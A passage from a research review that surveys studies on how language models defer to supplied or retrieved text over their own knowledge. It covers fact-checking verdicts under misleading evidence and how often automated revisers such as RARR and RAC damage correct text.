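The last column is calculated from the paper's breakdown by popularity. It differs from the published percentages because they exclude responses that matched neither answer. About half of Gemini's responses were excluded this way, so its published 11.8% is based on only 51 answers. Still, Gemini followed a lone false sentence 97.6% of the time without an instruction, so its deference was a default that an instruction could largely override. Llama and DeepSeek kept much of their deference even with the instruction.

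Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that even a leading model can struggle to ignore a passage. They used questions with more than one acceptable answer, identified the answer each model consistently favored, and then showed the model a passage. When the task was to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its favored answer 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed, but only 33.7% with a plausible passage that disagreed and 71.8% with an implausible passage.

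One example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributes the grooves to a boulder from an asteroid impact, a passage that cites the gravity of Mars as the cause is plausible, while one that cites a dance party is implausible. Stronger or weaker wording of the instruction changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

The plausible passages in this test came from real sources and supported answers that people also accept, so switching to those answers was not necessarily an over-correction. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences came without evidence, and the prompt warned about errors. That may be why telling a model to use its own knowledge worked much better there. A reviser is likely to encounter passages more like those in *Task Matters*, because a wrong web page usually gives some context for its claim.

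Repetition also increased reliance on the passage. Sun and colleagues added an explanation of the disagreement to some passages, and in a separate version repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the one with the explanation. Both changes improved performance when the task was to answer from the document. The explanation hurt performance more than repetition did when the task called for the model's own knowledge.

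A model's memory can also affect its answers. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its memory than with a passage that matched its memory. In another test, GPT-4o had to judge whether a response agreed with the reference answer that toothache can be treated at home. The response agreed but recommended putting motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. An agreement gate makes a similar comparison, so the model's own knowledge could affect its verdict even if it is told to judge only whether two texts agree.

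### Whether a document or a user makes the claim

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested whether models respond differently to a statement when the prompt attributes it to a user rather than a document. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic, along with a statement that a given answer was correct.

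On average, models that were initially right kept their answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted them and 31% of the time when a document did. Models that were initially wrong accepted a correct answer 87% of the time from a user and 90% of the time from a document. Presenting a statement as a document therefore made wrong statements noticeably more harmful but correct ones only slightly more useful.

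Li and colleagues also estimated how much a correct statement from each source raised the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. This estimate leaves out wrong statements, so 41% and 31% are more relevant to over-correction. The preference for documents nearly disappeared when they replaced template sentences with statements written to fit each question, which suggests that how well a statement is written can matter more than its source label.

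Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge also reduced deference, but only partly. The share of correct answers it kept rose from 45.3% to 56.5%.

These results give some reason to think a reviser will favor text labeled as evidence. But the claim in a reviser's prompt is part of a draft, not a user's opinion, and Li and colleagues did not test claims from drafts. The statements they used were also artificial and much shorter than most web pages.

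### What training contributes

After a model learns to continue text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. In the models Li and colleagues tested, this further training increased the influence of documents relative to users. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The ratio only compares these two outside sources, so it could fall even if the model came to rely less on both.

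This further training seems to make models less likely to follow short false statements. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models before and after this training. The models were shown false claims, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as one sentence or as a longer passage with invented support. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

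| Model | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Longer passage, before | Longer passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The training helped a great deal against the single sentence but very little against the longer passage, which is closer to what a search returns. Even the improvement on single sentences may not carry over to ordinary use, because Pandere and colleagues had the models complete plain text, without the chat format that the trained versions normally receive. The missing chat format could help explain why those small models resisted single sentences while Jeripity Venkata's much larger ones rarely did.

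Other studies also found that instruction training does not generally make models more susceptible to the text they are shown. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that most models were about as susceptible to contradicting text before instruction training as after it, or more so, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction training reduced the average harm from added context by 40% to 70% within each model family but did not eliminate it.

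Developers can also train models to defer more. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) describes a method that places relevant text before each training answer, so that the model learns to answer from that text and rely less on its own knowledge. Longpre and colleagues used altered passages to train for the same behavior. Deference is therefore partly a design choice, although the developers of a general-purpose model may not have considered revisers when they made it.

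Training a model to search may have a similar effect. The four search agents in RAG-Stress had the highest misleading rates as a group. Under the knowledge-first instruction, with the answer at the beginning, they averaged 36.9%, compared with 22.9% for the small open models and 8.6% for the large ones. They were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If most pages in training were accurate, copying from them would usually have earned a reward.

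That explanation is plausible but untested, because the agents differ from the other systems in more than their training. A cleaner test would compare each agent with the model it was trained from. Zhou and colleagues also turned off live search and gave the agents fixed passages, so the agents could not look for a second source as they normally would.

### Inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Earlier research identified context heads, which make an answer in the prompt more likely, and memory heads, which make an answer learned in training more likely.

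Pandere and colleagues located such heads by measuring their effect on the difference:

*L* = score of the answer in the prompt − score of the answer from memory

The scores are the numbers the model assigns to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. A head is more important if a small change in its output changes *L* more. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after instruction training, so the training seems to have adjusted existing heads rather than created new ones.

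A head that is active when a model follows the prompt might not cause it to do so. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average value. Before instruction training, this reduced the rate at which the models followed the false sentence by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Replacing five random heads from the same part of the model barely changed the rate on average. Suppressing memory heads raised the rate by a smaller amount, 4 to 25 points across all versions.

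This is good evidence that a few heads help cause deference in these models, but the setting was narrow. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, every answer was a single token, and most of the questions asked which sport an athlete plays. The interventions also used the one-sentence version, so they don't show that removing the same heads would stop a model from following a well-written page.

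The heads' labels may not be stable. *Memory vs. Context?* cites earlier work in which heads switched between the two roles after a slight change in the conflict, and in which the combined effect of several interventions was not simply the sum of their separate effects. Turning off one head may therefore be an unreliable way to control a reviser.

Jeripity Venkata cites two other mechanisms to explain why supplied text suppresses a model's own knowledge. In one, attention heads fail to retain information from the prompt. In the other, feed-forward layers overwrite that information with stored knowledge. Both would make a model ignore a passage, so they are poor explanations of why it follows one.

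In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) pushed models toward either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer. They used steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal activity. Copying was easier to induce, and they could trigger it from several places in the input. Recall was more fragile and depended heavily on intervening at the words that named the answer. The pattern held across three model designs and fits with how readily many models adopt a passage. But steering shows only what can trigger copying, and something else may trigger it when a model reads an ordinary web page.

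## Fact-checking verdicts that turn against true claims

A reviser usually decides whether a claim is true before it edits. RAC, for example, corrects only the facts it has labeled False. If it labels a true claim False, rewriting is the only step left before the claim is over-corrected.

### How PAVE sorts a model's verdicts

PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation) is Sun and colleagues' test of fact-checking models. Its claims come from QuanTemp (numerical claims), PolitiFact (statements by U.S. politicians) and Snopes (rumors). The paper reports 10,866 claims for this part of the test, although its introduction gives "over 7,000" for the whole benchmark.

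Each model first judges every claim ten times without evidence, answering only "support" or "refute". The verdicts then fall into four states based on confidence, meaning that all ten agree, and correctness.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | Known-Knows | Known-Unknows |
| Verdict varies | Unknown-Knows | Unknown-Unknows |

The main test's ten runs may be too few. In a separate check on Llama3-8B, the share of uncertain claims stopped changing only after about 20 runs, so the main test probably counts some unstable verdicts as confident.

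GPT-4o then produced misleading evidence in two ways. It replaced names, dates and places with others of the same type. In a published example, a passage about U.S. strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in March 2025 became one about strikes in Oman in March 2026. GPT-4o also wrote new passages to support the opposite verdict. For the true claim that tax loopholes reward companies for shipping jobs overseas, it wrote that the tax code rewards companies for investing at home.

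The prompt instructed models to use both the supplied information and their own knowledge, and gave neither priority. The table shows the models' persistence rates with misleading evidence and their correction rates with accurate evidence.

| Model | Correct without evidence | Persistence, confident | Persistence, uncertain | Correction, confident | Correction, uncertain | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
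| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 56.3% | 48.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.6% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 29.8% | 47.4% | −0.115 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 71.6% | 55.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 57.6% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% | −0.661 |

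After seeing misleading evidence, Llama3-8B changed seven in ten of the correct verdicts it had repeated in every run. Confidence helped four of the models keep their correct verdicts and made almost no difference to Phi-4, while Qwen3-32B and Llama3-8B kept their correct verdicts slightly less often when confident. A reviser that relied on a model's verdict only when the model repeated it consistently would still lose many correct verdicts.

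GPT-4o-mini's published margin of −0.521 makes the model look worse than it is, because it is the sum of separate margins for confident and uncertain verdicts, although only about 4% of the model's verdicts were uncertain. Accurate evidence corrected 24.7% of its confident wrong verdicts, while misleading evidence overturned 59.8% of its confident correct ones, a margin of −0.350. For uncertain verdicts, the figures are 57.6% and 74.7%, a margin of −0.171. Pooling all verdicts in proportion to their numbers gives a margin of about −0.33, which is still poor. Gemini's positive margin comes entirely from its uncertain verdicts, since its margin on confident ones is almost exactly zero.

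Mistral-7B's figures need special caution. Without evidence, it was right on only 14.7% of the claims, when random guessing would have scored about 50%. Its high persistence rate for confident verdicts is based on just 5.5% of the claims.

All seven models are small or superseded. Size made a large difference within the Llama3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version had a margin of +0.50. A reviser built on a current leading model may therefore do much better than the table suggests. But GPT-5.5's failures with outdated medical documents show that a strong model can still abandon correct answers.

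Most models, though not Llama3-8B, kept fewer correct verdicts when GPT-4o wrote a new passage than when it replaced names in the original evidence. For Mistral-7B, the drop was 56%. Xie and colleagues found the same contrast in question answering. Some of the name swaps may have been easy to resist because they didn't contradict the claim. For example, a passage about strikes in Oman in 2026 doesn't contradict a claim about Yemen in 2025.

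Three people checked 100 of the altered passages and judged, by majority vote, that 88% gave the intended misleading signal. The rest were unlikely to change a model's verdict, so the persistence rates may be slightly too high. On the other hand, PAVE shows a model only misleading evidence for these claims, while a real search often returns some good pages. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such mixtures by keeping the claim the same and changing the share of planted documents.

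### Are true claims easier to lose?

PAVE's persistence rate combines two ways of losing a correct verdict. Misleading evidence can turn a correct "support" into "refute", so that the reviser will try to rewrite a true claim, or a correct "refute" into "support", so that it will leave a false claim alone. Only the first can lead to over-correction, and Sun and colleagues do not report separate persistence rates for true and false claims, so PAVE doesn't show how often it happens.

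Refutations made up 86% of Mistral-7B's confident correct verdicts and over 59% of every other model's, so more than half of the verdicts behind the "persistence, confident" column concerned false claims. Most uncertain correct verdicts were "support", including 71% of GPT-4o-mini's. The paper concludes that models are more confident when they refute false claims than when they confirm true ones.

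This could put true claims at greater risk, since GPT-4o-mini kept fewer of its uncertain correct verdicts. But those verdicts covered only 1.8% of its claims, so this alone would lower its persistence on true claims by about a point at most. The mix of claims also matters, because if a test set contains mostly false claims, most correct verdicts will be refutations even for a model that favors neither answer. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites earlier figures in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' give a verdict of true or mostly true.

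More direct evidence comes from *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which tested a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The researchers hid verdict-revealing words in the justifications they gave the model. It followed justifications for refuting a claim 85.6% of the time, but those for supporting one only 26.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the remaining language of refutation, such as "hoax", was still clear, while "confirmed" could mean many things. They also suspect that the model had learned a bias toward judging claims under scrutiny false. The asymmetry is large, but it comes from an unusual kind of model and deliberately altered text.

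A fact-checker can also be designed to treat verdicts unequally. *CoVer* (2026) describes a system that rechecks only "Supported" verdicts. If the supporting passages are rumors, headlines or statements about something else, the system changes the verdict to "Refuted". This is sensible for catching misinformation, but it could lead a reviser to rewrite a true claim because its support is weak.

Biased searches may do less harm than these results imply. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that deliberately biased searches changed about half of the retrieved documents but shifted the overall distribution of verdicts by 4% or less. However, the distribution can stay stable even when individual verdicts change, if they switch in opposite directions.

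### True claims rejected despite accurate evidence

The second part of PAVE consists of 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025. Sun and colleagues took them from Wikipedia's current events page and kept those that the models rejected without evidence. They then gave the models accurate evidence and asked again.

Phi-4 still rejected 75.5% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.6%. DeepSeek-v3, the best model in the main test, rejected 42.8%, and Llama3-8B, the worst, rejected only 2.7%. A reviser that acted on these verdicts could damage a true claim even after a successful search.

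However, some of the rejections may be reasonable. One published claim lists a Hamas hostage video, an Israeli strike on a car in Gaza that killed five people, and three strikes in southern Lebanon. The evidence supplied for it describes a ceasefire agreement and later attacks in Lebanon, but mentions neither the video nor the car strike. A careful fact-checker might answer "not enough information", but the models could only choose "support" or "refute".

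Llama3-8B accepted nearly all of the new claims, yet accurate evidence corrected only 30.8% of its confident mistakes in the main test. If the model followed whatever it read, both figures should be high. It may instead lean toward "support" whenever the prompt contains evidence, which would earn a high score on a set of true claims. Persistence and correction rates for each label would show whether it does.

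Errors can also arise after a system has found the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checker built on a model with 9 billion parameters. One part of the study used small collections of relevant passages, so that searching was easy. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and in 33 of those cases it had all the necessary evidence. The model itself returned no definite verdict in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it returned a definite verdict, but the program's validation rules overturned it.

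One of those claims said that Labor Day cannot honor workers' contributions to the country. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but wrote "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim. Without that rule, a reviser would have left the false claim in place. The same kind of error on a true claim could lead a reviser to make it false.

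The rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%, on one set of real-world claims. That loss might still be acceptable for a reviser, because a verdict of "not enough information" can leave a true claim unchanged, while a wrong "refuted" encourages a rewrite. Pavlíček and colleagues also found that the system sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests, so whether a claim is kept may partly depend on chance.

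*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) finds the opposite problem in some fact-checkers, which often keep a verdict after researchers remove the evidence for it. The paper proposes training models not to do this. This training makes sense if every verdict has to rest on a document, but a reviser trained this way might stop accepting a true claim just because the search missed the right page.

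### A rule based on stability

Sun and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between a model's verdicts with and without evidence. They assume that bad evidence tends to make a model's verdict less stable, and they measure stability with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which shows how much a group of probability distributions differ.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask for a verdict several times without evidence, and record the probability *p* that the model gives to "true" each time.
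2. Do the same with the evidence in the prompt.
3. Calculate the divergence *D* separately for each group of runs.
4. Subtract the divergence with evidence from the divergence without it. If the result is at or below a threshold, keep the verdict given without evidence. Otherwise, use the verdict given with evidence.

The calculation starts with entropy, which measures how undecided a single run is:

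*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both verdicts a probability of 50%. The divergence is then:

*D* = *H*(average *p*) − average of *H*(*p*)

*D* is 0 when every run gives the same probability, whether the model is sure or undecided, and rises when the runs differ. The researchers used separate validation data to set the threshold, which is between −0.08 and −0.06.

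One example claim was that students arrested at school are twice as likely not to graduate. Without evidence, the model answered "support" in all ten runs, with nearly the same probability each time, and *D* was 0.0011. Given a misleading passage, it answered "refute" all ten times, but the recorded probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 and *D* rose to 0.2239. Subtracting the second *D* from the first gives about −0.223, well below the threshold, so the rule kept the correct verdict, "support".

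The paper also offers a version for models whose probabilities aren't available. It replaces *D* with the entropy of the votes. This version would fail on this example. The votes were unanimous in both groups, so both entropies and their difference are 0, and the rule would accept the misleading passage.

The table gives the results with five runs in each group. The average assumes that half of the evidence is misleading.

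| Model | Accuracy with misleading evidence | Accuracy with accurate evidence | Average | Best other method's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.0% | 65.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| Phi-4 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 62.2% |

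The rule had the best average for four of the six models, but the gain for GPT-4o-mini was tiny. On Phi-4, it did worse than asking the model whether the evidence was correct and ignoring evidence that the model rejected. The comparison also leaves out two obvious alternatives, always following the evidence and always ignoring it. Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of claims correctly without evidence in the main test, but averaged 63.0% with the rule in this comparison. The two tests may have used different claims, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about using the rule with that model.

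A more basic problem is that the rule compares how much the verdicts vary within each group and ignores whether the two groups disagree. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 95% in every run without evidence, and 5% in every run with a convincing false page. Both divergences are 0, so the rule picks the 5% verdict. It can protect a true claim only when the bad evidence makes the verdicts vary between runs, and a well-written false page may not. The rule also takes ten model calls per claim.

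### Who makes the opposing claim

The stability rule does not depend directly on the source or strength of the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both in *Confident but Conflicted*, a study of twelve health claims. Four were clearly false, such as one that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four were broadly defensible but too absolute, such as a claim that cold-water immersion right after weight training is "inherently counterproductive" for muscle growth. None was plainly true, so the study can measure over-correction only indirectly.

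Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, then wrote a statement contradicting its view. A second prompt attributed that statement to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. It also cited one of four levels of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomized trial. The model then rated the original claim again.

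The study's main score, which it calls trust elasticity, is:

steps moved toward the opposing statement / (source level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4, so a two-step move scores 2 after the Reddit user cites the pilot study but 0.125 after the WHO cites the trial. This scoring makes weak sources look more influential and can hide large changes caused by strong ones.

On the clearly false claims, average scores ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B, which Qi and Lerman describe as immunity. Yet all four models moved one to two steps on the scale toward those claims when the source was the WHO. On the defensible claims, every model had a higher average score, from 0.14 to 0.73, and Llama moved about three steps when the source was the WHO. The appendix calls these movements "backfire", meaning that the model hardened its original view. But the scores corrected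 for direction show that the models moved toward the opposing statement for most claims.

The most extreme shift was on the claim that static stretching before intense exercise doesn't improve performance and may raise the risk of injury. After the Reddit user cited the pilot study, Llama's verdict moved six steps, from one end of the scale to the other. Some movement on the defensible claims is reasonable because their wording was too strong. A reviser could fairly soften the stretching claim, but reversing it would probably replace a mostly sound statement with a worse one.

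The study is more informative about sources than about evidence, because its descriptions of the research report a link between two things without giving the direction of the link. A trial that links stretching with "athletic performance and injury incidence" could support the original claim as well as the opposing one, so a stronger trial didn't always give the model a better reason to change its answer.

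Genetic Literacy Project's *AI regularly passes on misinformation because it relies more on the source* (2026) describes a larger study with a similar result. Errors in realistic discharge notes from doctors misled 20 models more often than errors in social media conversations did. A reviser for medical text might therefore be most easily misled by errors in documents that look official.

Asking a model to grade the evidence first may not help much. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 models and found that their internal activity carried information about how strong the evidence for a clinical claim was, but the grades they gave when asked did not reflect that information.

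## How often revisers damage correct text

Verdicts and short answers show how a model responds to a bad retrieved page, but producing them doesn't involve revising text. A few studies have run complete revisers and compared the text before and after. None reports how many true claims became false, so the evidence is indirect and depends heavily on what each study counted.

### RARR on passages with good support

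Gao and colleagues looked separately at passages that raters had judged almost fully supported before editing. RARR left 90% of these passages unedited among PaLM's answers to factual questions.

That is encouraging, but the sample must have been small. PaLM's test set had 150 such answers, with an average attribution of 35.4% before editing. If the 90% comes from that set, fewer than 60 passages could have scored above 0.9, the cutoff for this group, because 60 such scores alone would raise the average above 35.4%. The 10% that were edited would then be about six passages at most, and the paper doesn't report whether those edits made anything false.

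The selection also made the test easy. RARR's own search had found pages that supported these passages, so most of the evidence agreed with the text. If the search for a true passage had returned only pages like the MeTV advertisement, the passage's low attribution would have excluded it from the group. The 90% figure therefore applies when RARR's evidence is good, and it could be very different when the evidence is misleading.

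Raters also judged whether each revision fully kept the intent of the original. The table compares RARR with EFEC, the older reviser trained on Wikipedia claims, and with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that can search and then revise its own replies.

| Reviser | Intent kept, factual answers | Intent kept, reasoning chains | Intent kept, dialogue | Attribution of factual answers, before → after |
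|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 16.0% | 6.0% | 39.7% | 35.4% → 48.3% |
| LaMDA | 26.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 18.3% → 30.4% |
| RARR | 90.0% | 92.6% | 95.6% | 35.4% → 43.4% |

EFEC raised attribution more than RARR did, mostly by cutting text. It was trained on single sentences, so when given a longer passage it tended to compress everything into one sentence or drop the later ones, which left less to support. This removed a lot of correct text, but mostly through deletion rather than over-correction. LaMDA's revisions often changed the style of the passage. Gao and colleagues point out that neither EFEC nor LaMDA was designed to preserve its input.

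Answer accuracy comes closer to measuring truth. It rose by roughly 5% on factual questions, but every reviser lowered it, by up to 2.6%, on reasoning chains, which are step-by-step arguments that lead to a yes-or-no answer. The paper offers two possible reasons for the drop. Some of the evidence was misleading, and RARR can correct one step without updating the steps that depend on it. Only the first would involve over-correction, and the accuracy figures can't show how much of the drop it caused.

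### Why a limit on large edits misses small errors

RARR's only check on a finished edit is a limit on its size. The limit is a sensible defense against one fault, which is that the editor sometimes replaces the passage with something close to the retrieved snippet.

A limit on edit size can't detect false edits, because an edit's size has little to do with its truth. In the passage about the Indian pay commission, RARR correctly changed the year of the commission's report from 2016 to 2015, an edit of one character. A limit strict enough to stop the false change from NBC to MeTV would also stop most useful corrections of names.

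Large edits can also be good. In one revision that Gao and colleagues present as a success, RARR edited a passage about the song "It's My Party", replacing one credited writer with four and shortening the description of the singer. Those changes exceed the 50-character limit, so RARR should have discarded them under the rule the paper describes. Perhaps the program applied the limit differently. Lowering the limit would block repairs like this one long before it blocked edits that introduce a wrong date or dose.

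Changing the search queries had a larger effect on how much RARR edited. When the system searched for the passage's own sentences instead of neutral questions, preservation on factual answers rose from 89.6% to 97.0%. But sentence queries can retrieve pages that merely repeat the text, which leaves false claims unedited too. The automatic attribution score rose by only 3.0 points with sentence queries, compared with 9.3 points with questions.

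### What a gate saves and what it blocks

The agreement gate is meant to block needless edits while allowing useful ones. Removing it from RARR lowered preservation on dialogue answers from 80.2% to 72.0%, much as it did on factual answers. Preservation measures wording, though, so this doesn't show whether the gate made the text more accurate.

Li and Flanigan tested RAC on biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. They scored each biography with FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports, as judged by another model. Models wrote some drafts from memory and others with a retrieved page in the prompt. Li and Flanigan then ran RAC both with its gate and with the gate removed so that every fact went to the corrector.

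In the table, each model corrected its own drafts.

| Model | Draft written from | Before | After, no gate | After, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Memory | 48.7% | 79.8% | 50.4% |
| | A retrieved page | 90.2% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Memory | 51.1% | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| | A retrieved page | 91.0% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Memory | 49.8% | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| | A retrieved page | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
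| GPT-3.5 | Memory | 78.9% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| | A retrieved page | 93.4% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

Without the gate, Llama 2 improved its poor drafts by 31 points but made its good ones almost nine points worse. With the gate, it barely changed either. Li and Flanigan conclude that a reviser should correct everything when the draft comes from memory and use the gate when the draft comes from retrieved text.

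The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the reviser broke a true fact. Let *f* again be the share of false facts it fixed and *h* the share of true facts it broke. If both rates were the same for the two kinds of draft, Llama 2's results without the gate give:

- 0.487(1 − *h*) + 0.513*f* = 0.798
- 0.902(1 − *h*) + 0.098*f* = 0.814

Solving these gives *f* ≈ 0.78 and *h* ≈ 0.18. The same calculation works for the other versions of RAC that the researchers ran on Llama 2's drafts, including two in which GPT-3.5 did the checking and correcting.

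| Reviser for Llama 2's drafts | False facts fixed | True facts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no gate | 78% | 18% |
| Llama 2, with gate | 3% | About 0% |
| GPT-3.5, no gate | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, with gate | 45% | 3% |

These figures are estimates. Errors that survive in a draft written from a good page may be harder to fix than errors from memory, so *f* may differ between the two. A revised biography can also add new facts or omit old ones, which changes the score without making any true fact false. The comparison still shows that Llama 2's gate protected true facts by blocking nearly every correction, while GPT-3.5's gate halved the damage and kept most of the benefit. How well a gate works depends on the model that runs it, and these models are now old.

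Most of this damage probably did not come from bad evidence. For the biographies, the researchers searched for the person's name plus "Wikipedia" and used the first Wikipedia page among the relevant results. FactScore then checked the finished text against Wikipedia. The reviser's evidence was therefore often nearly the same page used for scoring, so the reviser had little chance to copy a false claim that the scoring would catch. On the open web, false pages would add to the damage a reviser does through careless reading or rewriting.

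When the researchers replaced the search results with the exact reference pages, biographies that GPT-3.5 had drafted from memory scored 88.4% after correction, up from 88.2%. The same change helped much more at the writing stage, where it raised GPT-3.5's score from 93.4% to 97.6% before any correction.

Li and Flanigan also ran earlier revisers on the biographies GPT-3.5 wrote from retrieved pages. RARR lowered the score from 93.4% to 85.5%. CRITIC, in which a model searches and revises over several rounds, lowered it to 92.0%, while RAC and a slower system called EVER raised it to 93.7%.

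RARR's loss of 7.9 points is the clearest sign of damage in these comparisons, but it comes from a reproduction of the system. A published sample suggests that the reproduction did not enforce RARR's limit on large edits, so the original might have done less harm. In that sample, the reproduction rewrites nearly all of a draft biography of the actor Sara Paxton and adds film and television credits that the draft never mentioned. Small edits could add up to a change this large, but they would be unlikely to produce such a smooth new text.

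In the same example, RAC dropped three of the six Paxton films listed in the retrieved draft. It lost them when it split the text into facts, and they are missing from the final version. FactScore covers only the facts in the finished text, so the omission did not lower the score.

Another safeguard is to leave the whole text alone if the gate finds nothing false. When the researchers tried this on the drafts written from retrieved pages, GPT-3.5's score barely changed, from 93.6% to 93.7%, and the two Llama models' scores fell by 0.9 and 0.6 points. Rewriting may sometimes have removed errors that the gate missed.

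### Proofreading text that has no errors

Error-free text gives a simpler test, because a reviser has nothing to correct. Kai and colleagues included error-free paragraphs in CLFEC, their dataset of Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Elsewhere in the dataset, they planted errors in verified text. In one legal paragraph, for example, they changed the maximum fine under a cybersecurity law from 500,000 yuan to 300,000.

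They compared four ways of using the same language model:

- Prompting alone, where the model corrects the text without documents.
- Two-stage retrieval, where the model fixes the language first, then searches and fixes the facts in a second pass.
- One-pass retrieval, where the model searches and then fixes language and facts together.
- The agent, which can search more than once.

The table shows the edit rates on error-free text, in edits per 100 characters.

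| Model | Prompting alone | Two-stage retrieval | One-pass retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Paragraphs in the dataset average about 466 characters. In a correct paragraph of that length, DeepSeek-V3.2 with two-stage retrieval would make more than five edits, while the agent built on GLM-4.7 would make fewer than one.

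The paper reports that the agent reduced DeepSeek's edit rate by about 64%. That reduction is relative to one-pass retrieval, from 1.094 to 0.391 in unrounded figures. Relative to prompting alone, it is only about 15%. The paper also describes a rate of 1.154 as more than one character changed in every 100, but the measure counts edits, and a single edit can change several characters.

The first column of figures shows that the four models made 0.33 to 0.46 edits per 100 characters with no documents in the prompt. Misleading evidence can't explain those edits, so they reflect the models' general tendency to edit rather than the effect of retrieval. Kai and colleagues suggest that a model asked to correct a text tends to change something even when it finds no clear error.

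Adding one-pass retrieval raised the rate of needless editing by 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.62 for Qwen, but by only 0.10 for GLM, and it lowered Kimi's slightly. Retrieval therefore does not always increase the rate. Even for DeepSeek and Qwen, false or irrelevant pages may explain only part of the increase, because adding retrieval also changed the instructions and lengthened the prompt. Two-stage retrieval sends the text through the model twice, which gives the model two chances to make stylistic changes, and the second pass works on wording that the first may have altered.

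The researchers did not separate false edits from changes of style, so none of these figures is a rate of over-correction.

### Precision on factual errors

Paragraphs with planted factual errors show more clearly what the reviser does to facts. Precision is the share of a system's edits that match the reference corrections, and recall is the share of reference corrections that the system makes.

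| Model | Two-stage retrieval, precision / recall | One-pass retrieval, precision / recall | Agent, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% / 67.5% | 34.2% / 71.9% | 37.1% / 73.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.2% / 65.9% | 17.9% / 70.5% | 11.6% / 56.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38.7% / 72.2% | 52.6% / 77.7% | 43.4% / 66.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 33.9% / 70.4% | 55.6% / 68.5% | 49.6% / 74.6% |

For DeepSeek, moving from two-stage retrieval to the agent raised recall by less than six points but more than doubled precision, so most of the improvement came from leaving correct text alone.

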